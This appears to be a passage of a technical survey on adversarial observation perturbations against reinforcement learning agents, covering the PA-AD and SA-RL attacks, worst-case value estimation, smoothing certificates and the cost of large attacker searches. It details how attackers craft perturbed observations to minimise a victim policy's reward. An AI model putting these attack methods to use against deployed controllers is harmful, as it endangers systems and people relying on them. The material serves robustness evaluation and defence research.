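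The reachable policies are the action distributions that the attacker can produce by perturbing the observation. Suppose the car in the earlier example brakes with probability 0.9 after the true observation, and the attacker can change that probability to any value from 0.7 to 0.95. The perturbation set may contain an enormous number of images, but in this state the attacker is only choosing a number in that range. With three actions, the possible action distributions form a triangle, where each corner represents choosing one action with certainty. The reachable distributions form a region of the triangle that includes the victim's own distribution.

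The attacker does not have to search the whole patch. Let $p_0$ be the victim's own distribution in a state and $p$ the one the attacker produces. If some reachable distribution has the form

$$p + \theta\,(p - p_0), \qquad \theta > 0,$$

then the attacker could have pushed the victim further in the same direction. A perturbed policy is on the outermost boundary of the reachable set if the attacker has pushed as far as it can in every state. In the car's case only 0.7 and 0.95 qualify. With three actions, it is the outer rim of the patch. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that at least one optimal perturbed policy lies on this boundary. (Where every change would help the victim, the attacker leaves the observation alone.)

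The proof uses a result from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) about changing a policy in a single state. If the action probabilities in that state move along a straight line and the policy stays the same everywhere else, the values of all states move in the same direction or stay the same, because the change affects other states only through their chance of reaching the altered state.

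In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, an agent can wait for no reward or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the run. If it leaves with probability $\mu$ at each step, its value is

$$V = \frac{\mu}{1 - \gamma(1 - \mu)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.53 for $\mu = 0.1$, 0.81 for $\mu = 0.3$ and 0.91 for $\mu = 0.5$. The value always increases with $\mu$, though not linearly. If the victim normally leaves with probability 0.5 and the attacker can lower this to 0.1, the attacker therefore does more damage by going all the way to 0.1 than by stopping at 0.3.

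If an optimal attacker stops short of the boundary in some state, the victim's value cannot have risen between the victim's own distribution and the attacker's, because the attacker would then have done better to leave the observation unchanged. Since the value is monotonic along a line, it will not rise if the attacker continues to the boundary. The attacker can therefore move to the boundary without weakening the attack, and then do the same in the next state. The argument has to take one state at a time because a policy's value can fall and then rise again when the policy changes in several states at once.

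The theorem gives the distance an attacker should push the policy, but not the direction. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* illustrates this with a task of two states and three actions, in which attackers could shift the victim's action probabilities in one state by a distance of up to 0.2. One attack took as much probability as possible from the best action, another gave as much as possible to the worst, and MAD made the largest change it could. These three attacks reached different points on the boundary, but only a fourth, PA-AD, found the lowest value.

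### A director and an optimizer

PA-AD stands for "policy adversarial actor director". Only the director learns. The actor is the optimizer, which solves a new problem at each step.

Against a victim that chooses its actions at random, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero, because any probability taken from one action must go to the others. With three actions, the direction $(-1, 0.5, 0.5)$ takes probability from the first and divides it equally between the other two. The optimizer then looks for the observation that moves the victim furthest that way:

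$$g(d, s) = \arg\max_{x \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid x) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert \quad \text{with } \pi(\cdot \mid x) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \text{ pointing along } d.$$

The director faces an MDP much like SA-RL's, with the same states and discount factor. Its action is $d$ instead of a whole observation, and the optimizer becomes part of the environment along with the victim:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, d) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid g(d,s))\, P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \hat R(s, d) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid g(d,s))\, R(s, a).$$

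Any reinforcement learning method can train the director, which plans over the whole run, as SA-RL does.

A deterministic victim, such as a DQN, makes the problem simpler. The attacker can only choose among the inducible actions, meaning those that at least one observation in $B(s)$ makes the victim take. The director names a target action $\hat a$, and the optimizer looks for the observation that gives this action the largest lead over its closest rival:

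$$g(\hat a, s) = \arg\max_{x \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat a \mid x) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid x)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's action scores converted to probabilities. If any allowed observation gives the target action the highest score, the observation the optimizer chooses does too. If none does, the victim takes another action, and the director learns from experience what happens when it chooses that target. For a robot, the director chooses a set of torques, and the optimizer brings the victim's torques as close to them as it can.

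For an Atari game with 18 actions, the director picks one of 18 targets against a deterministic victim, or outputs 18 numbers against a stochastic one. SA-RL has to output 28,224 numbers. Even if it only moved each pixel up or down by the full budget, it would choose among about $10^{8,496}$ images at each step. The saving is smaller for robots such as Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers and whose action has 8.

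PA-AD also has an advantage at the start of training. An untrained SA-RL attacker produces mostly random perturbations, which barely affect the victim, so the attacker learns little about which perturbations lower the victim's reward. PA-AD's optimizer changes the victim's actions as much as it can from the first step, even while the director's choices are still random. On Ant, the victim's reward was already well below normal when PA-AD's training began.

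Searching over actions can help even when observations are short. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, each observation has only two numbers. With the same number of training steps, PA-AD reduced a DQN victim's score to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200, while SA-RL reduced it to −128. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* attributes the gap to sparse rewards, which give an undirected search little feedback. In CartPole, an easier balancing task, both attacks reached the same result, but PA-AD reached it sooner.

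### What the optimality theorem assumes

A second theorem states that an optimal director and the optimizer together form an optimal attacker. For victims with random policies, this follows from the boundary theorem. For victims with deterministic policies, it holds because the director can obtain any inducible action by specifying it.

Both parts have to be exact. In practice the director is a trained network, and it can miss a damaging plan for the same reasons that SA-RL can. The optimizer is usually approximate as well. Against ordinary victims it takes a single FGSM step. Against random victims it also relaxes the requirement that the change point exactly along $d$, and maximizes

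$$\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid x) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, d\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the change points along $d$ and lower otherwise, so the optimizer may produce a larger change even if it points slightly away from $d$. The weight $\lambda$ seems to matter little. The score in Pong stayed between −18 and −20 as $\lambda$ varied from 0.2 to 5.

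If a weak optimizer, such as a single gradient step, never finds the observation that induces a certain action, that action is missing from the director's MDP, and more training will not add it. SA-RL avoids this problem because its network can output any observation in $B(s)$, but that set may be too large to search. The director searches a smaller set that may lack the best option. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* argues that the size of the search is the worse problem in large tasks.

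Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the victim's network, because the optimizer computes gradients through it. An attacker without this access could compute the perturbations on an imitation of the network, as the Snooping attack does, but the theorem would no longer apply.

### Large gains on images, mixed results on robots

In the Atari test, both learned attacks used the same learning method and trained for 5 million frames against each DQN victim. Each score below is an average over 1,000 games. The "best one-step attack" is the most damaging of four gradient attacks that do not learn to plan ahead.

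| Game | Budget ($l_\infty$) | Natural | Random noise | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
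| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |

SA-RL did little more damage than random noise in any of the seven games, so it had barely begun to learn. The test therefore shows how much faster PA-AD learns, but not how SA-RL would do with far more training. Still, anyone who stopped at 5 million frames and relied on SA-RL would have estimated the Pong policy's score under attack at 20, although an attacker with the same budget could make it lose every point.

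PA-AD's lead over the one-step attacks is better evidence that planning helps, since those attacks also use the victim's gradients. The lead is large in RoadRunner and Alien, but in Seaquest it is only 33 points, which is within sampling noise. In Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham, PA-AD reached the lowest score the game allows, so that score is the worst-case value for those three policies.

PA-AD was also the most damaging attack in six games against victims trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which sample their actions from a probability distribution. In RoadRunner, the victim's score fell from 34,367 to 2,773 under PA-AD but was 36,550 under SA-RL.

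The budgets are very small. In Pong, the budget is 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase these perturbations, as it would those of Huang and colleagues.

In its robot experiments, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* used the same ordinary PPO policies and attack budgets as Zhang and colleagues' 2021 comparison of six attacks. The table gives the victim's average reward over 50 runs.

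| Task | Numbers in observation | Numbers in action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL in three of the four tasks, even though its results are the best of 50 trained attackers, while Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 for SA-RL. The difference is largest on Ant, which has by far the longest observation. But observation size can't fully explain the results, because Walker2d and HalfCheetah have observations and actions of the same size, yet a different attack did more damage in each.

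SA-RL's lead on HalfCheetah is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In theory, the best possible PA-AD attacker should do at least as much damage as any SA-RL attacker, so either the director's training or the one-step optimizer must have missed an attack that SA-RL found. On Ant, SA-RL missed a more damaging attack than the one it found. Although both methods have optimal formulations, the attackers they train may not be optimal.

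Training often fails for both SA-RL and PA-AD attackers. On Walker2d, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tried 216 combinations of training settings for each attack. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the victim's reward down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 it earns without an attack. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers got it below 2,000. Trying five combinations at random would give about a 67% chance of finding such an attacker with PA-AD and a 2% chance with SA-RL. Each PA-AD attacker also took 20 to 24% less time to train on the three tasks that have training times for both methods.

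A later comparison is less favorable to PA-AD. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained each attack with two learning methods, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. The table shows their results against ordinary PPO victims, averaged over 20 runs. These victims differ from those above, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

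| Task | SA-RL with PPO | PA-AD with PPO | SA-RL with SAC | PA-AD with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 871 | 1,460 | 2,828 | 2,683 |
| Walker2d | 1,961 | 2,098 | 540 | 624 |
| HalfCheetah | −61 | −21 | −128 | −65 |
| Ant | 511 | 143 | 588 | −404 |

When both attacks used PPO, SA-RL was clearly stronger on Hopper and PA-AD on Ant, while the gaps on Walker2d and HalfCheetah were small enough to be noise. On Hopper and Walker2d, the learning method mattered more than the choice of attack. SA-RL trained with SAC left the Hopper policy with most of its natural reward of 3,018, but training the attack with PPO instead cut that reward by more than two thirds. On Walker2d, SAC produced the stronger attackers. A tester who chose PPO based on the Hopper results would have estimated the Walker2d policy's reward under attack at 1,961, more than three times its reward under SA-RL with SAC.

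## Bounding the worst case without training an attacker

If a trained attacker misses the most damaging plan, the victim's measured reward will be higher than its true worst case, and the error cannot be detected from the result alone. WocaR-RL, a training method from Liang and colleagues, therefore estimates the worst-case value without training an attacker. It works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state, then follows the consequences of the most harmful ones.

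### A minimum over inducible actions

Against a deterministic victim, choosing an observation from $B(s)$ amounts to choosing one of the inducible actions:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(x) : x \in B(s)\}.$$

Let $\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the optimal attacker alters every later observation. Liang and colleagues call it the worst-attack action value. The worst-case value of a state is the lowest one the attacker can reach:

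$$\underline{V}^\pi(s) = \min_{a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s)} \underline{Q}^\pi(s,a).$$

They compute it with the worst-attack Bellman operator, which turns any guess $Q$ into a new one:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^\pi Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This update leaves the true worst-attack action value unchanged. After action $a$, the agent collects its reward and arrives in $s'$, where the optimal attacker induces the action with the lowest worst-attack value, which is the minimum in the formula. The update is also a contraction, for the same reason as the earlier recursion for the worst-case value, so the true worst-attack action value is its only fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it.

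With a budget of zero, the attacker can induce only $\pi(s)$, and the operator gives the ordinary $Q^\pi$. If the attacker could induce every action, the operator would give the return of the worst possible behavior in the environment.

On the five-lane road, this calculation gives different values for the two routes, unlike the earlier bounds. If the attacker can misreport the lane by one, it can induce the policy to move down in lane 1 on the route near the pit, which gives that route a value of −10. It cannot induce that move in lane 2 on the safe route, whose value is 10.

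The formula does not fit a victim that samples its actions, because an attacker can shift the action probabilities but cannot choose which action is sampled. Liang and colleagues apply it to the deterministic version of the policy, which is the one researchers normally test. For PPO, this version always outputs the mean torque.

### How relaxation enlarges the set

Finding the inducible actions exactly requires knowing every output the network can produce over $B(s)$, which is rarely feasible. Convex relaxation instead computes guaranteed limits on the output, layer by layer. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit on each number through the network.

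These limits can be loose. Take

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The first term ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. Interval propagation subtracts these ranges as if the terms were independent, which gives $[-1, 2]$. But both terms contain the same $x$. When $x$ is negative, the second term is 0 and $f(x) = x + 1$. When $x$ is positive, the terms always differ by 1. The true range is therefore $[0, 1]$, a third as wide. An output of −1 would require $x$ to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second.

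Tighter methods, such as CROWN, track this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Here $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies above the line $x$ and below the line $(x+1)/2$, and the first term is $x+1$. Subtracting, $f(x)$ is at most 1 and at least $(x+1)/2$, which is never negative, so these bounds give the exact range. In a deep network, the bounds from these methods are usually somewhat loose too, and they take more computation.

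The limits on the network's output then give a set of possible actions, as Liang and colleagues explain in their appendix. For a robot, the set is a box containing every combination of torques within the limits. The box includes raising one torque and lowering another even if an attacker can only raise or lower the two together. For a DQN, the set excludes an action only if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other action. If three actions have scores in the ranges 4 to 7, 5 to 6 and 1 to 3, only the third is excluded.

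The relaxed set contains every action the attacker can induce, so the minimum over it is no higher than the true minimum. Each update with the relaxed set therefore gives values no higher than the exact update would, and the same holds at the fixed point. Solving the relaxed recursion exactly thus gives a lower bound on the worst-case value.

A lower bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose a loose relaxation counts moving down as a possible action in lanes 1 and 2 on the safe route along the road. The computed value then drops from 10 to −10, which makes the two routes look equally bad again, even though no attacker with this budget can push the agent below lane 2.

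The guarantee also depends on using the right budget. Andam and colleagues found that the original WocaR-RL code used interval propagation with a fixed budget of 0.01 in every environment. The usual MuJoCo budgets are 5 to 15 times as large, so the resulting action sets can omit actions that attackers can induce. In that case, even an exact solution may overestimate the worst-case value.

### A critic trained on stored samples

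The relaxed recursion still needs a table of states and the transition probabilities, which researchers don't have for a simulated robot. Liang and colleagues therefore train a network $Q_\phi$, the worst-attack critic, on steps $(s, a, r, s')$ that the agent has already recorded. The training target for each step is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \hat{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_\phi(s', a'),$$

where $\hat{A}_{\text{adv}}$ is the relaxed action set. Training reduces the average squared difference between $y$ and $Q_\phi(s,a)$. The recorded runs need not contain any attacks, because the reward and the next state depend only on the true state and the action. The attack enters only through the minimum, as a hypothetical choice in $s'$. When the policy changes, old samples remain usable and only the action sets need updating.

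Liang and colleagues argue that a trained attacker may make a policy look too robust, whereas their method computes a lower bound on the policy's value under attack. The bound holds for the exact fixed point, but the critic only estimates that point. Training makes the critic's error small on average but doesn't limit it in any particular state. For joint torques, they search for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may stop at a different action and so make the target too high. Ordinary runs also contain few of the states that attacks lead to. An Ant agent that has learned to run forward rarely runs backward, so the critic has little data on the kind of failure that SA-RL caused.

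To check the critic, Liang and colleagues compared its average estimate during training with the policy's reward under PA-AD on Walker2d and Ant. For policies trained with WocaR-RL, the estimate followed the trend of the measured reward, but on a very different scale. On Walker2d, the axis for the estimates runs from −4 to 2 and the axis for the rewards from 0 to 4,000. They attribute the difference to reward normalization, which rescales rewards to keep training stable.

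The check supports using the critic to see whether a policy is becoming more robust during training. It cannot confirm that the critic's estimates are lower bounds, because the estimates and the rewards are in different units. Even if the units matched, an estimate below the reward under PA-AD could be above the worst-case value, since PA-AD may have missed a stronger attack.

The greedy worst-case reward of Oikarinen and colleagues is an older shortcut that runs the environment and takes the action that looks worst at each step. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case value, because a greedy choice can miss the most damaging plan and a relaxed action set may include actions that no attacker can cause.

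### Reweighting ordinary runs

Advis, which Andam and colleagues introduced in September 2026, needs no critic for the worst case. It uses importance sampling, which takes runs of one policy and estimates how a new policy would perform. Runs count for more if the new policy would produce them more often than the original policy does.

For a PPO policy, Andam and colleagues first use relaxation to find limits on the mean torque under attack. They then look at each recorded action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If the advantage is positive, they assume the attacker moves the mean as far from the action as the limits allow, which makes the action less likely. Otherwise they assume the attacker moves the mean as close to it as possible. Writing the resulting probabilities as $\pi^{wc}$, the weight of a run $\tau$ and the estimate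 from $N$ runs are

$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\, G(\tau_i),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return of the run.

Suppose a single torque has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the mean by up to 0.2 either way. The agent draws a torque of 0.5. If this was a good action, Advis uses a mean of −0.2, and the step's weight is 0.887. If it was a bad action, Advis uses a mean of 0.2, and the weight is 1.083.

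These weights multiply along the run, so a hundred good actions with a weight of 0.887 each give the run a total weight of about six millionths. Other runs can get enormous weights, so a handful of runs may determine the whole estimate, which then varies greatly from one batch to the next.

Andam and colleagues reduce this variance in several ways. During training, they raise the budget gradually so that the attacked policy starts out close to the ordinary one. They weight each reward only by the steps up to that point, because later actions cannot have affected it. They can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. If two runs have returns of 100 and 40 and weights of 0.2 and 0.6, dividing by the number of runs gives 22, which is lower than either return, while dividing by the total weight gives 55. The second estimate is biased in small samples, but it has much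 lower variance and approaches the same answer as the number of runs grows.

They also cap extreme weights, and they compute weights over short windows instead of whole runs to keep the products manageable. But unless the weights carry over from one window to the next, the estimate misses the effect of an early false observation on a much later fall.

Andam and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent for the worst-case performance, because $\pi^{wc}$ is not the victim's behavior under the optimal attacker. The advantages come from ordinary runs, so they measure how good each action is if all later observations are correct. In the earlier five-step task, action c leads to the edge of a drop, from which an undisturbed victim recovers. If the victim sometimes takes the poor action b, then c has a positive advantage and Advis makes c less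 likely, although the optimal attacker would induce it.

There is also an error in the other direction, because Advis picks a separate mean for each recorded action, whereas a real attacker has to choose one observation before the victim draws its action. The estimate can therefore be above or below the worst-case value. Reweighting also cannot create outcomes that no recorded run contains. If the agent never falls in ordinary runs, an estimate that divides by the total weight will never be as low as the return from an early fall. Andam and colleagues use the estimate to train policies, and measure the policies' robustness separately by attacking them.

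### Certificates for policies with added noise

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the policy's value under attack. The simplest kind concerns individual actions. If no observation in $B(s)$ changes the victim's action at any step of a run, the attacker cannot affect that run. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if this condition fails at even one step, the certificate gives no practical guarantee on the total reward. This requirement is severe in Pong, where a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is moving away from the paddle.

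Randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification, can bound the total reward directly for a policy that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before acting. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy observations look much the same with and without the attack.

The attacker has one $l_2$ budget $B$ for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps in any way. If the noisy policy reaches a certain total reward with probability $p$ when there is no attack, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

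$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for a budget of 0.2 and 0.63 for a budget of 0.4.

The proof is difficult because the attacker can react to earlier noise, so the noisy observations no longer follow a shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues show that the formula gives the lowest probability any such attacker can force, which corresponds to using the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct a task and a policy for which the bound is exact, so no formula based only on $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ can give a tighter bound. In most tasks, though, the true loss may be much smaller.

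In Pong and CartPole, the certified average reward of the noisy policies was higher than the measured reward of ordinary policies under attack. This is good evidence for adding noise, but the certificate does not bound the reward of the ordinary policy, because adding noise produces a different policy.

Whole-episode budgets are also much tighter than the per-step budgets in the MuJoCo tests. A Hopper attacker who can change 11 numbers by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps can make a total change with an $l_2$ size of $0.075 \times \sqrt{11{,}000} \approx 7.9$. To keep a probability of 0.99 from falling below one half at that budget, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.4, which is more than three times each sensor's normal spread and would hardly let a hopper stay upright.

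Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give the attacker an $l_2$ budget $\epsilon$ at every step and study policies that choose among a few actions by their $Q$ values. One of their smoothed policies averages each $Q$ over many noisy copies of the observation and then takes the best action. The averages change slowly as the observation changes, so a clear lead protects the chosen action. If the two highest averages are $q_1$ and $q_2$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

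$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right].$$

For $q_1 = 0.6$, $q_2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this radius is about 0.013. More noise increases the radius only if it does not shrink the lead too much.

Similar radii show when the third-best action becomes possible, and so on. Wu and colleagues use them to build a tree of every run that an attacker with a given budget might cause, and the lowest return in the tree is a lower bound on the reward. In effect, they solve the worst-attack recursion by following each possible run. The method requires a deterministic environment. The tree can also grow quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million runs, so the search discards branches that cannot affect the bound and reuses earlier results.

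Wu and colleagues' other smoothed policy draws one noise sample per step, like that of Kumar and colleagues. Over $H$ steps, a per-step budget of $\epsilon$ adds up to at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. If this total equals $\sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. In this example, their bound on the mean return subtracts about 80% of the range of possible returns, so it is usually much looser than the median bound.

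*CROP*'s tree search and percentile bound both cover attackers that adapt during the run, although Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that *CROP* covers only attackers that do not. Adaptive attackers matter because the optimal attacker of an SA-MDP reacts to the current state. The tree search accounts for them by considering every action an attacker could cause in each state. For the percentile bound, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for adaptive attackers with a total budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$.

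Mu and colleagues return to a budget for the whole episode, measured in either $l_2$ or $l_1$, and bound the mean total reward of a policy with fresh noise at each step. Kumar and colleagues had bounded this mean by certifying the chance of passing each of several reward thresholds, which loses information about rewards between the thresholds. Mu and colleagues instead limit how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole runs, and find the lowest mean reward possible within that limit. This reduces to a convex optimization problem with two unknowns. They choose the unknowns using 1,000 sampled runs and compute the bound from 10,000 more, so that it holds with 99% confidence. Their bound was higher than Kumar and colleagues' at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

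A mean can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, extend the method to a measure that penalizes variation, the exponential utility

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

With $\beta = -0.2$, a policy that always returns 5 has a utility of 5, while one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a utility of 2.8. This utility never exceeds the mean return, so a lower bound on the utility is also a lower bound on the mean return.

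The certificate again applies to a policy with fresh Gaussian noise at each step and an attacker with a single budget for the whole episode. Li and colleagues state it for any $l_p$ norm with finite $p$, assuming that the attacker alters only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues supports this assumption for $l_2$, and also for $l_1$, because a perturbation's $l_1$ size is never smaller than its $l_2$ size. The assumption can fail for $p$ above 2. For example, if each observation is a single number, an attacker with an $l_4$ budget of $\epsilon$ can reach a total $l_2$ size of $3.2\epsilon$ by spreading the budget over 100 steps, but only $\epsilon$ by using it all on the first step. The experiments use only $l_1$ and $l_2$.

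In Lunar Lander and CartPole, policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds at large budgets than policies trained on average reward, but very strong risk aversion lowered the bounds again. A machine-repair task illustrates a possible reason: the cautious policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so misreading severe wear is less likely to change its decision.

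### Closing the gap from both sides

Apart from sampling error, these methods and the earlier attacks place the worst-case value in an interval:

$$\text{certified lower bound} \le \text{worst-case value} \le \text{reward under any attack}.$$

A policy's worst-case value lies between its certified lower bound and its reward under the strongest known attack. This range can only narrow as stronger attacks lower the upper end and tighter relaxations raise the lower end. Suppose one policy earns 900 under the strongest known attack and has a certified bound of 200, while another earns 700 and has a bound of 600. The first policy's worst-case value could be anywhere from 200 to 900, so the second may be more robust even though it earns less under attack. The ranking is certain only if one policy's certified bound exceeds the other's reward under attack.

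The lower and upper bounds on the worst-case value must refer to the same policy, perturbation set and measure of return. A certificate for a noisy policy cannot be paired with an attack on the original policy, nor can a bound for a whole-episode budget be paired with one for a per-step budget of the same size. The worst-attack critic and Advis can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case value, so they provide neither bound.

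Sometimes a policy's reward under attack equals the lower bound on its reward, as when PA-AD reduced the DQN policy's score in Pong to the game's minimum. In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that for some policies the bound from the tree search equaled the reward under a gradient attack over a wide range of budgets. In Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small budgets. Policies with the same reward under attack also had very different certificates, so the attack results alone did not show which ones were safe.

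For robots with continuous actions, a lower bound on the worst-case value is usually unavailable. Liang and colleagues note that methods that only smooth a policy's outputs rarely give a meaningful guarantee on reward in this setting, and the tree search needs a small set of possible actions. The published MuJoCo comparisons therefore rely almost entirely on attacks.

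## What it costs to learn attackers, and what too few of them hide

An attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case value, and how close that estimate is depends on finding a damaging attacker. Training an attacker requires its own runs in the environment, often as many as the victim's training took. An attacker that has to set more numbers usually needs more runs, as SA-RL's failure on Atari showed. Success also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so evaluators train many attackers and keep the most damaging one. Each new victim requires a new search because the victim is part of the attacker's environment. Reusing old attackers still gives a valid upper estimate, but probably a loose one.

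### Training an attacker alongside the policy

Training a policy against a learned attacker also requires runs to train the attacker. ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, alternates between two steps. First the policy stays frozen while the attacker collects a batch of runs and learns to lower the reward. Then the attacker stays frozen while the policy collects a batch under attack and learns to raise the reward. The policy can't reuse the first batch, because the attacker has changed since then and PPO is an on-policy method, which learns only from runs of the current networks. A policy that trains for 2 million steps therefore needs another 2 million for its attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues also say that such methods take twice the usual number of training steps.

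The training times that Andam and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah show the doubling. Collecting runs took 0.77 hours for ATLA and 0.38 hours for each of three robust training methods without an attacker. In total, ATLA took 2.53 hours and ordinary PPO took 1.18. PA-ATLA took 4.57 hours. Nearly all of its extra time over ATLA went into collecting runs, when PA-AD's optimizer has to compute a gradient through the victim at every step.

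Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL to avoid the extra training that learned attackers require. In 2022 they reported that it needed half as many steps as the ATLA methods on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. It also took 50% less training time than the best earlier method on the first three tasks, and 32% less on Ant.

WocaR-RL needs fewer steps by design, but how much time it saves depends on the method it is compared with. In the 2026 measurements, it took 2.49 hours, about 45% less than PA-ATLA but under 2% less than ATLA. It collected half as much data as ATLA, but longer optimization offset most of the time this saved, taking 2.1 hours compared with 1.73 for ATLA's policy and attacker together.

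Training takes longer on images. Neither ATLA nor PA-ATLA has a DQN version, partly because of the computation required, so Liang and colleagues could not compare WocaR-RL with them on DQN policies. They compared three methods on Atari, none of which trains an attacker, and these took between 17 and 35 hours per policy.

### 2,328 attackers for one policy

Andam and colleagues used the same very large search in two papers from September 2026, the one that introduced Advis and the one that corrected the bound on lost value. For every training method and task, they trained the following attackers from scratch.

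| Attack | Settings tried | Attackers (three per setting) | Training steps per attacker | CPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.2 or 1 million | 172 |
| All | 776 | 2,328 | | 1,382 |

The settings form a grid, which for SA-RL combines five learning rates for the attacker's policy, five for its value network, and two options for each of three other choices, such as how to keep the perturbation within the budget. The three attackers per setting differ only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Each trained attacker was then tested against the victim in 1,000 runs.

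Andam and colleagues contrast their 2,328 attackers with the 30, 50 or 216 in earlier work. The increase is smaller if we count settings and compare each attack separately. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 search was already nearly as wide for SA-RL, though much narrower for Robust Sarsa. The larger change is that Andam and colleagues run a wide search with all three attacks against every policy and try every setting three times.

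Evaluating eight training methods on three tasks took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on a single processor core. That excludes training the policies and running the preliminary attacks used to choose which policies to evaluate in full.

Training one policy took roughly one to five hours of wall-clock time. This can't be compared directly with CPU-hours, because a CPU-hour is one core working for an hour and a training run may use several cores at once. Environment steps allow a fairer comparison. The policy trained for 2 million steps, and its 2,328 attackers together trained for about 4.2 billion, roughly 2,000 times as many.

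PA-AD attackers took the most CPU time to train, at 43 minutes each, compared with 28 for SA-RL and 24 for Robust Sarsa. PA-AD had trained faster than SA-RL in the original experiments, but its smaller search space saves little time on the tasks here, whose observations have only 11 or 17 numbers. Training this many attackers would be far harder on images. If an Atari attacker took 10 hours to train, 2,328 of them would take more than 23,000 hours for one policy in one game.

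### Good settings rarely carry over

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one policy also did so against others. Andam and colleagues tested this with PA-AD. They trained one policy with each of six defenses, attacked each policy using all 432 settings, and listed the 5% of settings that left it with the least reward. They then compared each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and two lists of 22 settings that share 4 have a similarity of $4/40 = 0.1$.

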